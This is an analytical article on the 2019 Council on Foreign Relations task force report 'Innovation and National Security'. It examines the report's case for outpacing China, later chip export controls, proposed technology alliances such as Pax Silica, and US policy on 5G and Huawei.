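# The 2019 Council on Foreign Relations Task Force on Technology Competition with China, Alliances and the Pentagon

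## The report and its case for outpacing China

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American think tank and membership organization that publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It also sponsors task forces, which meet in private to seek agreement on a policy question and are responsible for their own reports. CFR itself takes no position. *Innovation and National Security* (Manyika, McRaven and Segal), a task force report from September 2019, warned that the United States was losing its lead in technology, mainly to China. It called for an urgent response over the next five years and set out a plan.

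James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, led the Task Force with William McRaven, a retired admiral who had commanded US special operations forces. Adam Segal, a CFR specialist on China and cyberspace, directed the project and wrote the report. Of the 20 members, 12 came from investment firms, technology companies and start-ups, including Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Four held posts at universities or research institutes. Some members had business in China. Jerry Yang sat on the boards of Alibaba and Lenovo, and Jim Breyer co-chaired IDG Capital, an investment firm based in Beijing.

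Members who signed the report endorsed "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", but could disagree with particular findings or recommendations. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of institutions such as Apple and MIT. Members could also add a signed additional or dissenting view at the back of the report, which contains three such statements, signed by six members in total. Any single recommendation therefore may not reflect the view of a particular member, such as Schmidt or Hoffman.

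The plan has four pillars: research funding, talent, the adoption of new technology by the defense sector, and alliances. They follow Segal's account of how American innovation has worked since 1945, when Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief, made the case for federal support of basic science. Government pays for research that is too risky for a company, universities carry it out and train people, and firms turn the results into products. The plan includes defense adoption because a military gains little from those products if it cannot buy them quickly. Alliances add scale. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Report Launch of CFR Independent Task Force on Innovation and National Security*, a transcript of the launch event, Segal conceded that there was "no way the U.S. is going to outspend China", a country with more than four times as many people, so the United States had to outpace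 it by some means other than spending more.

The Task Force wanted federal research spending to rise from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year, with up to $20 billion a year more for universities over five years. It also proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in science and technology, and permanent residence for foreigners who earn advanced degrees in those fields.

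### The argument about China

The report's case begins with spending on research and development (R&D). Chinese R&D spending grew thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015 and reached $254 billion in 2017. Manyika and colleagues put that at about 45 percent of the American level, or 88 percent after adjusting for purchasing power. They expected Chinese spending to equal or pass American spending sometime after 2030.

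The 45 percent does not fit the report's other numbers. An earlier page puts all American R&D in 2017, public and private, at $496 billion, and $254 billion is 51 percent of that. For 45 percent to be right, the American total would have to be about $564 billion. The $496 billion is probably the mistake, because it would mean that American spending fell from 2016. A National Science Foundation brief cited in an endnote gives totals of $495 billion for 2015 and an estimated $510 billion for 2016.

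The choice of measure matters more than the slip. If Chinese spending grows 5 percent a year relative to American spending, China would catch up about 14 years after 2017 from a starting point of 51 percent, which agrees with the forecast, but in less than three years from 88 percent, the figure based on purchasing power. The Task Force's own purchasing-power figure therefore implied that China would catch up in the early 2020s, a less reassuring date than the "after 2030" it gave.

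China is also training more scientists and engineers. Its universities awarded 359,000 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2000 and 1.65 million in 2014. By 2007 China was producing more doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering than the United States. In 2016 it took the lead in the number of scientific papers published, and a study by the publisher Elsevier and the news outlet Nikkei found it ahead in high-impact papers in 23 of 30 fields with clear technological uses. Counts of degrees and papers favor a country as large as China, and the Task Force acknowledged doubts about the quality of some programs. The Elsevier result is harder to dismiss because it counts only influential papers.

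China also used industrial policy to support its technology companies. A 2014 plan for integrated circuits involved a reported $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money and aimed to have Chinese firms make 70 percent of the chips that Chinese industry uses. Made in China 2025 offered manufacturers cheap loans, research subsidies and help in buying foreign competitors. A third plan aimed to build an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. The Task Force condemned Chinese theft of intellectual property, but Manyika warned at the launch against treating the whole challenge as theft. He pointed out that Chinese universities now ranked among the ten best in AI research.

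Civil-military fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian technology industry to its military modernization, turns this from an economic contest into a military one. President Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2009, and in January 2017 his successor, Xi Jinping, created a high-level commission to coordinate it. The seven largest state funds devoted to it reported more than 362 billion yuan in capital, about $57 billion. Since AI and similar technologies have both civilian and military uses, the Task Force feared that commercial progress would reduce or even erase the American advantage in weapons. The funds' capital shows China's intent, but not how much useful technology has reached its military.

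Manyika and colleagues conceded that China had several weaknesses. It spent only about 5 percent of its R&D money on basic research, against 17 percent in the United States. Based on the totals above, that is roughly $13 billion against $84 billion, a far wider gap than the one in overall spending. Chinese firms depended on American technology in critical areas, especially semiconductors. State direction often led to waste and corruption. Researchers fabricated results, and grants went to the well connected. The Communist Party was also reasserting control over technology companies that had flourished with less interference.

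### Objections to the race

In July 2019, two months before the report appeared, five China specialists (M. Taylor Fravel, J. Stapleton Roy, Michael Swaine, Susan Thornton and Ezra Vogel) published an essay in the Washington Post titled "China Is Not an Enemy". They criticized American policy in general, arguing that making an enemy of China was counterproductive. Manyika and colleagues list the essay in their first endnote as part of a growing debate. The Task Force partly agreed with it. It warned of "costs to painting all Chinese technological progress as a threat" and wanted Chinese institutions to join research on carbon capture and resilient food supplies. But it also wanted the United States to be the predominant power in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and several other fields for two decades, which Beijing seems bound to see as a race.

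Kara Swisher, the technology journalist who moderated the launch, raised a different objection with the Task Force. She believed China was already pulling ahead in many critical areas, but she doubted that Americans should want to win an arms race in facial recognition, which lends itself to authoritarian rule. Manyika replied that surveillance data needed very strict rules, while data on health or climate could train AI systems without compromising values. Segal gave a stronger answer. He said that the United States could help set the norms for a technology when it led unchallenged, and that China was now exporting surveillance systems to Africa and elsewhere. That is a good reason to stay in the competition, though it leaves open whether a government can lead in such a technology while restraining it.

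Some also suspect that talk of a race with China serves the technology industry. Swisher came close to this view when she said she did not want public priorities to follow what billionaires choose to fund. The Task Force's membership gives the suspicion some support, since some members had commercial interests in defense contracting. But members' interests differed. Alarm about China helps companies that sell to the Pentagon, while companies that sell to China want fewer restrictions, and the Task Force asked for narrow ones. Much of the new money in the plan would go to federal research agencies and universities, but this only partly answers the suspicion, because university leaders also sat on the panel.

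Abby Joseph Cohen of Goldman Sachs asked from the audience how anyone could convince politicians that the matter was urgent. She and Manyika had served on an earlier competitiveness panel under the COMPETES Act, and Congress had taken up almost none of its twenty-odd suggestions. (She placed this in the Clinton years, but the act dates from 2007.) According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, McRaven answered that this was a "Sputnik moment", that the gap was narrowing fast, and that the United States might be unable to recover once China was stronger. Manyika added that China had been a much weaker competitor when the earlier panel met.

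Cohen had asked what would make Congress act, but both men explained why it should. Segal had been more careful in the report's summary, where he wrote that this time "there is no Sputnik satellite circling the earth" to provoke a response. Everybody noticed the Soviet launch in 1957, and federal R&D investment nearly doubled by 1961. A trend in research budgets can't prompt the same recognition and response. McRaven seemed to know this, and said that without that recognition, this would be one more task force report on somebody's desk.

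### Outpacing and slowing

The report's central strategic claim is that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it." By slowing China down, it means export controls, limits on Chinese investment and restrictions on Chinese students and scientists, while the four pillars are its plan for outpacing China.

Manyika and colleagues gave several reasons for the ranking. Controls deprive American firms of Chinese customers, and so of revenue that could fund research. More seriously, a government that has watched Washington use a supply chain for political ends will pay to build its own. Chinese officials had already responded to the sanctions on Huawei by redoubling their efforts in semiconductors. Foreign suppliers may also replace American ones, which is why the Task Force wanted the United States to coordinate controls with its allies.

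The report's best historical example was space. The United States tightly controlled sales of space technology to China for three decades. China still built its own satellite navigation system and landed a vehicle on the far side of the moon, while the American share of the commercial satellite industry fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 40 percent in 2018. The example is only suggestive, because the Task Force did not separate the effect of controls from that of ordinary foreign competition, and nobody knows how much faster China would have moved without the controls.

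The Task Force still supported export controls. It said the rules were overdue for an update and approved of the June 2019 ban on chip sales to Sugon, a supercomputer maker with ties to the Chinese military. But it called such measures "necessary but secondary" and wanted them to be as narrow as possible. Putting controls second makes sense if they lose their effect as China adapts, while a strong research base keeps producing new technological leads.

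Laura Tyson, a Berkeley economist who had chaired Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, pressed the point in an additional view that three other members joined. She wrote that trade and investment restrictions "may slow China's technological advance but will not stop it". She wanted them only for technologies essential to national security, and only in concert with allies and through bodies such as the World Trade Organization. She thought the rest of the relationship should mix competition with cooperation, above all on climate change, on which the two governments had worked together under Barack Obama. But she thought the United States might have to develop its own supply of the most critical technologies, in some cases from American or allied companies producing on American soil.

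### The test of the chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it widened the rules a year later. The restrictions were a large-scale attempt to slow China's progress, and they exploited its dependence on foreign suppliers, which the Task Force had listed among its weaknesses.

A second CFR task force assessed the results of the controls in November 2025. Its co-chair Gina Raimondo had run the Commerce Department when the controls began and had reason to defend them. In *U.S. Economic Security*, Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues reported that advanced chips had kept reaching prohibited countries. China was still one to two generations behind in chip production, but it was making progress in lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon, and in packaging chips together. They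 concluded that controls at best slow an adversary "only temporarily".

Enforcement was part of the trouble. In 2021 the responsible bureau had 190 agents and analysts for more than 32 million exports of multiple-use items, with three agents in China and Hong Kong. Its largest fine, $300 million, was more than twice the estimated profit on the illegal deal but well below the revenue. Meanwhile, Chinese AI models narrowed the gap with American ones on four leading benchmarks by an average of 80 percent in 2024. American institutions still produced more notable models that year, 40 to China's 15.

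The best argument for controls is that temporarily delaying China may be worthwhile. Muzinich and colleagues warn that being even months behind a rival with a code-breaking quantum computer could do serious damage, and a few months may matter in AI too. The narrowing of the benchmark gap does not prove that controls failed, because Chinese developers might have done even better with unrestricted chips. Leakage is as much a reason to enforce the controls more strictly as to abandon them. But the delay has a downside, because China can apply pressure of its own. In 2025, its restrictions on rare-earth exports temporarily halted foreign manufacturing lines.

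Washington has not settled the matter. By 2025 it was taking a share of the revenue from some strategically important exports, so it earned money only if the sales went ahead. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips in overseas data centers, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported. The rule took effect on November 19. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) adds that lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The administration was divided over foreign sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Stuttaford's National Review opinion piece, *Nvidia* (2026), called the tightening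 good and overdue, and asked whether Beijing would retaliate. The argument had reached the Senate Banking Committee by December 3, when Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang testified there, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported.

Four years of patching loopholes are consistent with what the 2019 Task Force said about slowing China. Its case for outpacing China is harder to judge, because Washington tried only parts of the program. Manufacturing incentives drew $450 billion of private investment into semiconductors, and Muzinich and colleagues expect the American share of leading-edge chips to rise from 15 percent in 2024 to 23 percent by 2030. Private investors supplied $109 billion of the $114 billion that the United States invested in AI in 2024. China invested an estimated $98 billion, more than half of it public. The Task Force had insisted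 that private investment could not replace federal research. Private investment has done much to build AI systems, but that is little evidence of whether it can support the basic science behind the next technology.

Tyson was the only person to sit on both panels. The second panel worried about America's reliance on China, which by 2025 supplied 70 percent of its rare earths and nearly all of the heavy ones, along with circuit boards and drug ingredients. In 2019 the striking dependence had been China's need for American chips. The new panel concentrated on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and proposed producing critical inputs at home or in allied countries. Its recommendations on controls were close to those of the first panel: fewer controls, higher penalties, and regular reviews to drop items already available worldwide. It also added a set of questions for officials to answer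 before they intervene in a market, which the first report had lacked: whether a market problem threatens national security, whether the measure is aimed at that problem, whether it can work, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including retaliation.

The new panel's main recommendations did not include general funding for basic research, which had been the first pillar in 2019. Tyson argued for it in another additional view, writing that federal money for university research was itself an instrument of economic security and that deep cuts in the current budget were impairing it.

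## The proposal for a technology alliance

The Task Force wanted allies partly for their size. *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020), a study by Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, showed that China had caught up with the United States in research spending by 2017. But the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, together still spent far more than China, although getting them to act together was difficult.

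### The plan

Manyika and colleagues asked the State and Treasury Departments to create the alliance. They looked for countries that had strong technology of their own and shared American worries about what new technologies might do to democracy and international stability. The ten they named were the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) plus Estonia, Germany, India, Israel and Japan. The alliance would start with only 10 to 15 members, because a small group can agree on a position more easily.

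Members of the alliance would try to agree on norms for AI and for how states behave in cyberspace. They would align their export controls, their rules on arms sales and their reviews of foreign investment, so that a Chinese buyer refused in one country could not go to another. Basic research would stay free of controls, so members would have to agree on where basic research ends. That is hard in AI, where scientists in many countries work together and publish their papers and code. The alliance would also run joint research in fields such as batteries, chips and quantum computing, and American agencies would set aside part of their budget increases to pay for it.

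Several related proposals came with the alliance:

- **Data.** The Commerce Department would seek agreements that let data cross borders securely. China can pool data from many industries, and allied firms could reach a similar scale only by sharing.
- **Standards.** Industry would go on leading the American side, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology would study where companies needed government help against increasingly active Chinese competitors.
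- **Start-ups.** Tax incentives and public investment would help young American firms invest and sell in technology hubs such as Bengaluru, Lagos and Santiago. Five rich countries had hosted almost 75 percent of American multinationals' foreign research in 1989, but only 43 percent in 2014.
- **Defense.** The Pentagon would buy more from companies in allied countries and open two existing programs to more of them: the National Technology and Industrial Base, which then joined the United States to Canada, Britain and Australia, and the Technical Cooperation Program, a research forum for the Five Eyes.

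The Task Force also wanted Chinese institutions to join research run by the alliance on hydrogen, water, carbon capture and food.

Parts of the proposal soon ran into difficulty. The Task Force had offered Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers between the EU and the United States, as a model, but the EU's highest court struck it down in July 2020, and a replacement took three years. On defense, Kliman and colleagues judged that the research forum could not grow beyond the Five Eyes because its work was secret and purely military. They also considered expansion of the industrial base uncertain, because American arms-export rules were already obstructing trade among its four members.

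### Why controls need allies

If Washington restricts sales to China without its allies, foreign suppliers can replace American ones. The Task Force expected European, Israeli, Japanese and South Korean firms to do so. Similarly, a Chinese company that cannot buy an American robot maker can look for a German one. The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought a leading German robotics firm. But Washington can act alone where American companies have no serious foreign rival, at least until one appears.

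Manyika and colleagues used the satellite industry as an example of the harm controls can do. The American share fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 63 percent by 2005 and 40 percent by 2018. They cited no source for these figures and did not say whether "industry" meant building satellites, launching them or selling services from them.

Export controls could plausibly have caused some of the decline in the American share. In 1998 Congress passed a law that put commercial satellites under the rules for weapons exports from March 1999, and those rules covered American components wherever the finished satellite was going. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no restricted American parts. The timing partly fits, since the American share fell by about 3.3 percentage points a year until 2005 and by 1.8 points a year afterward.

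But the figures start in the year the rules tightened, so they can't show whether the American share was already falling. There is also no figure between 2005 and 2018, which prevents a useful comparison of the share just before and after Washington relaxed the rules for most commercial satellites in 2014. A country's share can also shrink while its sales grow, if other countries build their own industries. Losing China as a customer is unlikely to have halved the American share of a world market. American firms probably lost some business because of the controls, but three percentages aren't enough to tell how much.

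The Task Force's other number came from Stephen Ezell and Caleb Foote of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They estimated in May 2019 that new controls could reduce exports by $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years, depending on how strict the controls were and how many other countries joined in. The high figure comes to about $11 billion a year, less than half a percent of American exports in 2018. That loss would be small for the economy but could be serious for the few firms that would bear it. Because the range reflects both factors, it can't be used to calculate how much of the loss an alliance would prevent.

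### The missing chipmakers

If controls work only when the countries that make substitutes take part, the list of ten has odd omissions. It leaves out the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. It also leaves out South Korea, even though the Task Force counted South Korean firms among the likely replacements for American ones. South Korea is important because of its memory chips. According to the trade association WITA, SK Hynix and Samsung make over 95 percent of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. High-bandwidth memory was obscure in 2019, but the two firms already led the market for ordinary memory chips.

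The list left room for up to five more countries, so the Task Force may have expected to add them. Still, it included Estonia, which is admired for its digital government and has no comparable role in chips. The Task Force seems to have chosen countries more for their views on norms than for their control over supply chains.

Kliman and colleagues corrected the omission of the Netherlands six months later, urging Washington and Tokyo to work with the Dutch on restricting chipmaking equipment. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government had already failed to renew ASML's license to ship its most advanced machine to China. Broader alignment took until 2023. The United States acted first, issuing rules in October 2022, while Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many comparable tools. The Biden administration then negotiated with countries that *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025)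 describes as both key players in semiconductors and among America's closest allies.

The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither country named China in its rules. In September 2024 the Dutch took over the licensing of two older ASML models that Washington had restricted on its own authority. That December the Commerce Department exempted both countries from new American rules on foreign-made equipment because they had similar controls.

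This history supports the Task Force's premise, since the American rules had a large gap until two other governments closed much of it. It gives weaker support to the proposed alliance, because three countries made most of the equipment that mattered and could negotiate without involving seven others.

### The T-12, Common Code and their critics

Others took up the idea in the fall of 2020. In *Foreign Affairs*, Jared Cohen of Google and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, proposed a "T-12" of leading technological democracies that included South Korea but not the Netherlands. Martijn Rasser of CNAS and colleagues, working with researchers in Germany and Japan, proposed an alliance framework called "Common Code". Their proposed founding group included South Korea, the Netherlands and the EU.

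Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, questioned such plans shortly after Joe Biden's election. *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, his article on the Council on Foreign Relations' own website, addressed the T-12 and a similar "T-10". It did not mention the Task Force, but most of its objections apply to the Task Force's plan as well.

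Feldstein thought an alliance had to choose its purpose. A group meant to deny China technology needs intelligence sharing and common export controls, while one meant to promote democratic norms needs diplomacy, and officials have too little time to do both well. The Task Force had given one body both jobs. At the launch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Segal described the alliance as a way for partners to work out where they could stop the flow of technology, where they should cooperate and where they might agree on norms. That is a sensible agenda for a first meeting, but it postpones the choice of purpose. Kliman and colleagues had a better answer, which was a flexible structure in which different countries worked on narrowly defined problems.

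A small alliance would also leave out countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where Feldstein expected much of the competition with China to take place. The Task Force's program for start-ups abroad would have reached some of these regions, but only as markets and research partners, with no say in the rules.

EU members have handed most digital policy to the EU, so Feldstein argued that it would be a mistake to invite just two or three of them. The Task Force had invited Germany and Estonia. Common Code addressed the objection by giving the EU a seat. The objection is strongest for privacy, online platforms and AI regulation, and weaker for export controls, where national governments still issue the licenses. The Dutch government, for example, imposed the restrictions on ASML.

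At the launch, Peter Fatelnig, an EU official in Washington, asked whether the Task Force had considered how other regions were dealing with the same problem. Manyika replied that the group had thought about Europe and Japan as allies in innovation and as markets, and knew that they would "make their own choices" about technology, but that its recommendations were for the United States. The answer was fair, but a plan that depends on other governments' cooperation should explain why they would cooperate.

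Kliman and colleagues tried to supply one, drawing on nearly 40 interviews and visits to Japan, Israel and Norway. The Japanese government paid for the study, which may help explain the prominence it gives Japan, but the differences it found between countries are believable. Japan shared the US view of China and, in 12 sectors, had cut the foreign stake that triggers a review from 10 percent to 1 percent. Australia was also worried about China, but it already belonged to the defense industrial base and had less to gain from a new group. Israel saw China mainly as an economic opportunity, and its planned investment reviews would not cover its commercial technology sector.

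The study also described an existing group of 15 advanced industrial nations that shared information about threats to sensitive technology. Governments already had a forum of about the size the Task Force wanted, but they lacked a reason to accept lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation. Kliman and colleagues proposed easier investment in the United States and fewer license requirements for defense trade as rewards for allies that protected technology.

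### What governments built

No government created the alliance in the form the Task Force proposed. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, founded in 2021, came closest to Feldstein's advice to repair old ties first. It dealt with the EU as a whole and covered export controls, investment reviews, standards and AI. The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024 and none in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office.

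Defense cooperation went further, but mostly among the Five Eyes. Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021. The pact is best known for submarines, but its second part covers AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. Congress added New Zealand to the industrial base in 2022. In 2024 the State Department lifted license requirements for much of the defense trade among the three AUKUS countries, the kind of reward Kliman and colleagues had recommended. The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025, and the pact remained in place.

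Pax Silica is now the closest equivalent to the alliance the Task Force proposed. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and energy. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported that it had 24 members by then. On November 15, ten of the countries involved signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups.

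| Group | Members besides the United States |
|---|---|
| Task Force list, 2019 | Australia, Canada, Estonia, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| T-12, 2020 | Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Common Code, 2020 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom, European Union |
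| San Francisco Declaration, first signers, 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |

Six of the Task Force's ten countries, including the United States, signed Pax Silica in San Francisco. The newcomers Qatar and the United Arab Emirates show how far the purpose had moved from defending democratic norms, since both are monarchies that offer capital and energy. Taiwan, the most important maker of advanced chips, has endorsed Pax Silica's principles but is not a member, which WITA attributes partly to diplomatic constraints over its status.

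The new declaration is also less substantial than the Task Force's plan. It contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on the Financial Times. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared that broad American rules would limit their freedom to regulate. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from the records it examined how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

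Some of the resistance is local. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, Maxwell reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026). Washington has also drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could not join both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Choosing between the two would be hard for the undecided countries Feldstein had in mind.

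Feldstein's last objection, that the United States could not lead until it had settled its own policy, has held up best. Washington has asked its partners to coordinate export controls while letting Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China for a 25 percent fee. Pablo Chavez, a CNAS fellow quoted in CEPA's *Pax Silica*, called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributed the softer American policy to fear of China's controls on rare earths. The United States tightened its chip rules in November, which partly addressed the objection, but an ally that gives up Chinese customers at Washington's request still cannot be sure that an American company won't be allowed to serve them.

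## 5G and Huawei

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, was just coming into service when the Task Force reported. Manyika and colleagues expected it to carry data 50 to 100 times faster than existing networks and to become basic infrastructure for AI and driverless vehicles. Huawei, a Chinese company that received government subsidies, was the leading seller of 5G equipment, with 40 contracts signed and 70,000 base stations (the radio units that connect phones to a network) shipped to Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

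The Task Force drew heavily on *The 5G Ecosystem* (Medin and Louie, 2019), a study by the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), the Pentagon's outside advisory committee. Medin and Louie argued that whichever country first builds a new generation of networks also shapes the products that run on it. AT&T and Verizon had built fast 4G networks early, American companies designed phones and services for them, and those products then spread around the world. Medin and Louie expected China to do the same with 5G. Eric Schmidt and Eric Lander sat on both the DIB and the Task Force. Bloom (2019), in *A post-Western wireless ecosystem*, pointed out that Medin was a Google vice president and Louie a venture capitalist.

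The Task Force adopted the study's claim that China had about 350,000 base stations able to run 5G, nearly ten times the American number. That figure is probably too high, since the Chinese government counted only about 130,000 5G base stations at the end of 2019. Deloitte had reported in 2018 that China had built 350,000 wireless sites of all kinds since 2015, compared with fewer than 30,000 in the United States, and the DIB's figure may be a garbled version of that count. China did go on to build 5G base stations faster than any other country, and had more than four million by the end of 2024.

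### Why no American company could replace Huawei

No American company made the radio equipment that links phones to a network, and the main alternatives to Huawei were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Lucent had merged with the French firm Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia later bought the combined company. Motorola sold most of its network business to a Nokia joint venture in 2011. The Task Force concluded that Washington should reward research and domestic manufacturing in critical technologies and block mergers that would leave supply to a few foreign companies, but this advice came at least a decade late for 5G.

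Huawei's revenue grew from about $28 billion in 2009 to $107 billion in 2018, while Ericsson's fell from $27.9 billion to $23.9 billion and Nokia's from $57.6 billion to $26.6 billion. These figures somewhat overstate Huawei's gains on its rivals, because Nokia sold its phone business in that period and Huawei built a large one. But Huawei could charge far less than its European rivals for network equipment, which Manyika and colleagues attributed to subsidies, a guaranteed share of the Chinese market and real innovation. Medin and Louie thought Chinese equipment was often better as well as cheaper.

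Changing suppliers is also difficult. Each manufacturer connects its base stations in its own way to the core, the central systems that route traffic and check users' identities. An operator with Huawei base stations may therefore struggle to use another company's core, and replacing a supplier can mean rebuilding most of the network.

### The verdict on the Trump administration

In May 2019 Donald Trump authorized the Commerce Department to stop American networks from using equipment made by companies controlled by "adversary governments." The department also put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, so American firms needed a license to sell to them. Intel, Qualcomm and other chipmakers stopped supplying Huawei, and Google said it would no longer provide Android and its apps for Huawei's phones. A month later, during trade talks with Xi Jinping, Trump agreed to allow sales of widely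 available components to Huawei.

Manyika and colleagues approved of publicizing the security risks and keeping Huawei out of American networks, but they called the Entity List "too blunt an instrument". It hurt American suppliers, from which Huawei said it had bought $11 billion of components in 2018, and encouraged China to make its own. They also objected when Trump relaxed it, because trading away a security measure suggests that it was never about security and gives other countries less reason to heed American warnings.

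The two complaints are consistent if the Task Force objected to bargaining over the sanctions rather than to relaxing them. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since relaxing a rule that is too blunt ought to improve it. A narrower rule, with published security reasons and no link to trade talks, would have satisfied both complaints, but the Task Force did not describe one for Huawei.

### Spectrum

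The first remedy was to find better frequencies for 5G in the United States. American carriers were concentrating on the high band, which carries a lot of data but only over short distances. Walls, leaves and even people can block the signal. Mid-band signals travel farther, and most other countries were using them, but much of the American mid-band belonged to the government, especially the military.

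A test that Google ran for the DIB shows how much this mattered. It modeled 5G transmitters on 72,735 existing towers and rooftops:

| | High band (28 GHz) | Mid-band (3.4 GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Americans covered at 100 megabits per second | 11.6% | 57.4% |
| Americans covered at 1 gigabit per second | 3.9% | 21.2% |

The high band did far worse in this test even though it had more spectrum. Reaching 72 percent of Americans at the lower speed with the high band would have required about 13 million transmitters on utility poles and cost $400 billion.

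The Task Force wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reassign mid-band spectrum to 5G and to free federal agencies' low-band spectrum, which covers long distances at lower speeds. It also wanted Washington to help cities and states approve small cells, the short-range transmitters that fill gaps between towers. The FCC had already limited local fees and set deadlines for these approvals in 2018.

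On mid-band spectrum, the government largely did what the Task Force asked. Three auctions between 2020 and early 2022 offered 450 megahertz and raised about $108 billion. The largest, for $81 billion, covered frequencies that satellite companies had been using. Medin and Louie had thought mobile networks would have trouble sharing that band, and the FCC avoided sharing by moving the satellite services into part of it and clearing the rest. The government also moved faster than they had feared. They wrote that sharing federal spectrum had historically taken more than five years, but the auction for one Pentagon band ended 17 months after the Pentagon agreed to open it in August 2020.

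Carriers began using the former satellite band in January 2022, after a dispute over interference with aircraft instruments. They were roughly two years behind China in mid-band service, while many analysts had expected a five-year gap for 5G as a whole. The FCC's power to hold auctions lapsed from March 2023 until July 2025. When Congress restored that power, it shielded the military's 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz band from auction, part of which the DIB had urged the Pentagon to share.

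The Task Force also wanted the federal government to fund several university centers to work on 5G security and begin research on 6G. In 2022 the National Science Foundation and its partners, including the Pentagon and nine companies, awarded about $44 million to university projects on future networks, a small sum compared with the auction receipts. Manyika and colleagues expected 6G in about 15 years, but the industry is now aiming for around 2030.

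### Competing with Huawei abroad

For countries that saw a threat from Huawei but could not afford the alternative, the Task Force proposed loans and loan guarantees from the US International Development Finance Corporation, which finances projects in developing countries. Cheaper credit would reduce the price advantage that Huawei had over Ericsson and Nokia. In 2021 the agency promised up to $500 million to a consortium, including Vodafone, that had won a telephone license in Ethiopia, on condition that the money not pay for Huawei or ZTE equipment. (ZTE is China's other large network supplier.)

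In a larger deal in 2023, Sweden's export credit agency backed $2.2 billion of financing for Reliance Jio, an Indian operator, to buy 5G equipment from Ericsson. The deal shows that public credit can help pay for an alternative to Huawei. But India had already left Chinese companies out of its 5G trials, so the deal doesn't show that credit can persuade an operator that would otherwise choose Huawei.

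For allies that would not ban Huawei, the Task Force suggested common standards for inspecting and installing equipment. Its model was a statement issued in Prague in May 2019 after a meeting of officials from about 30 countries. The statement was an imperfect model because it was not binding and because it advised governments to consider a foreign state's influence over a supplier, which inspecting equipment cannot determine.

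Manyika and colleagues also wanted Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and other officials to stop threatening to withhold intelligence from allies that used Huawei. The United States receives intelligence from those allies too, so carrying out the threat would have damaged its own security.

### What allies decided

The Task Force based much of this advice on a forecast that many countries would not follow the United States in banning Huawei completely. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had restricted Huawei by then, but officials in Britain, France and Germany said they could manage the risk by inspecting equipment and keeping Huawei out of sensitive parts of their networks.

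| Country | Position in 2019 | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Manage the risk | No new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020; removal by the end of 2027 |
| France | Manage the risk | Limited licenses, expected to phase out Huawei's 5G equipment by 2028 |
| Germany | Manage the risk | Removal from the core by the end of 2026; base stations under review |
| India | Reluctant to exclude Huawei | Chinese firms left out of 5G trials in 2021 |
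| Canada | Undecided | Ban announced in 2022 |

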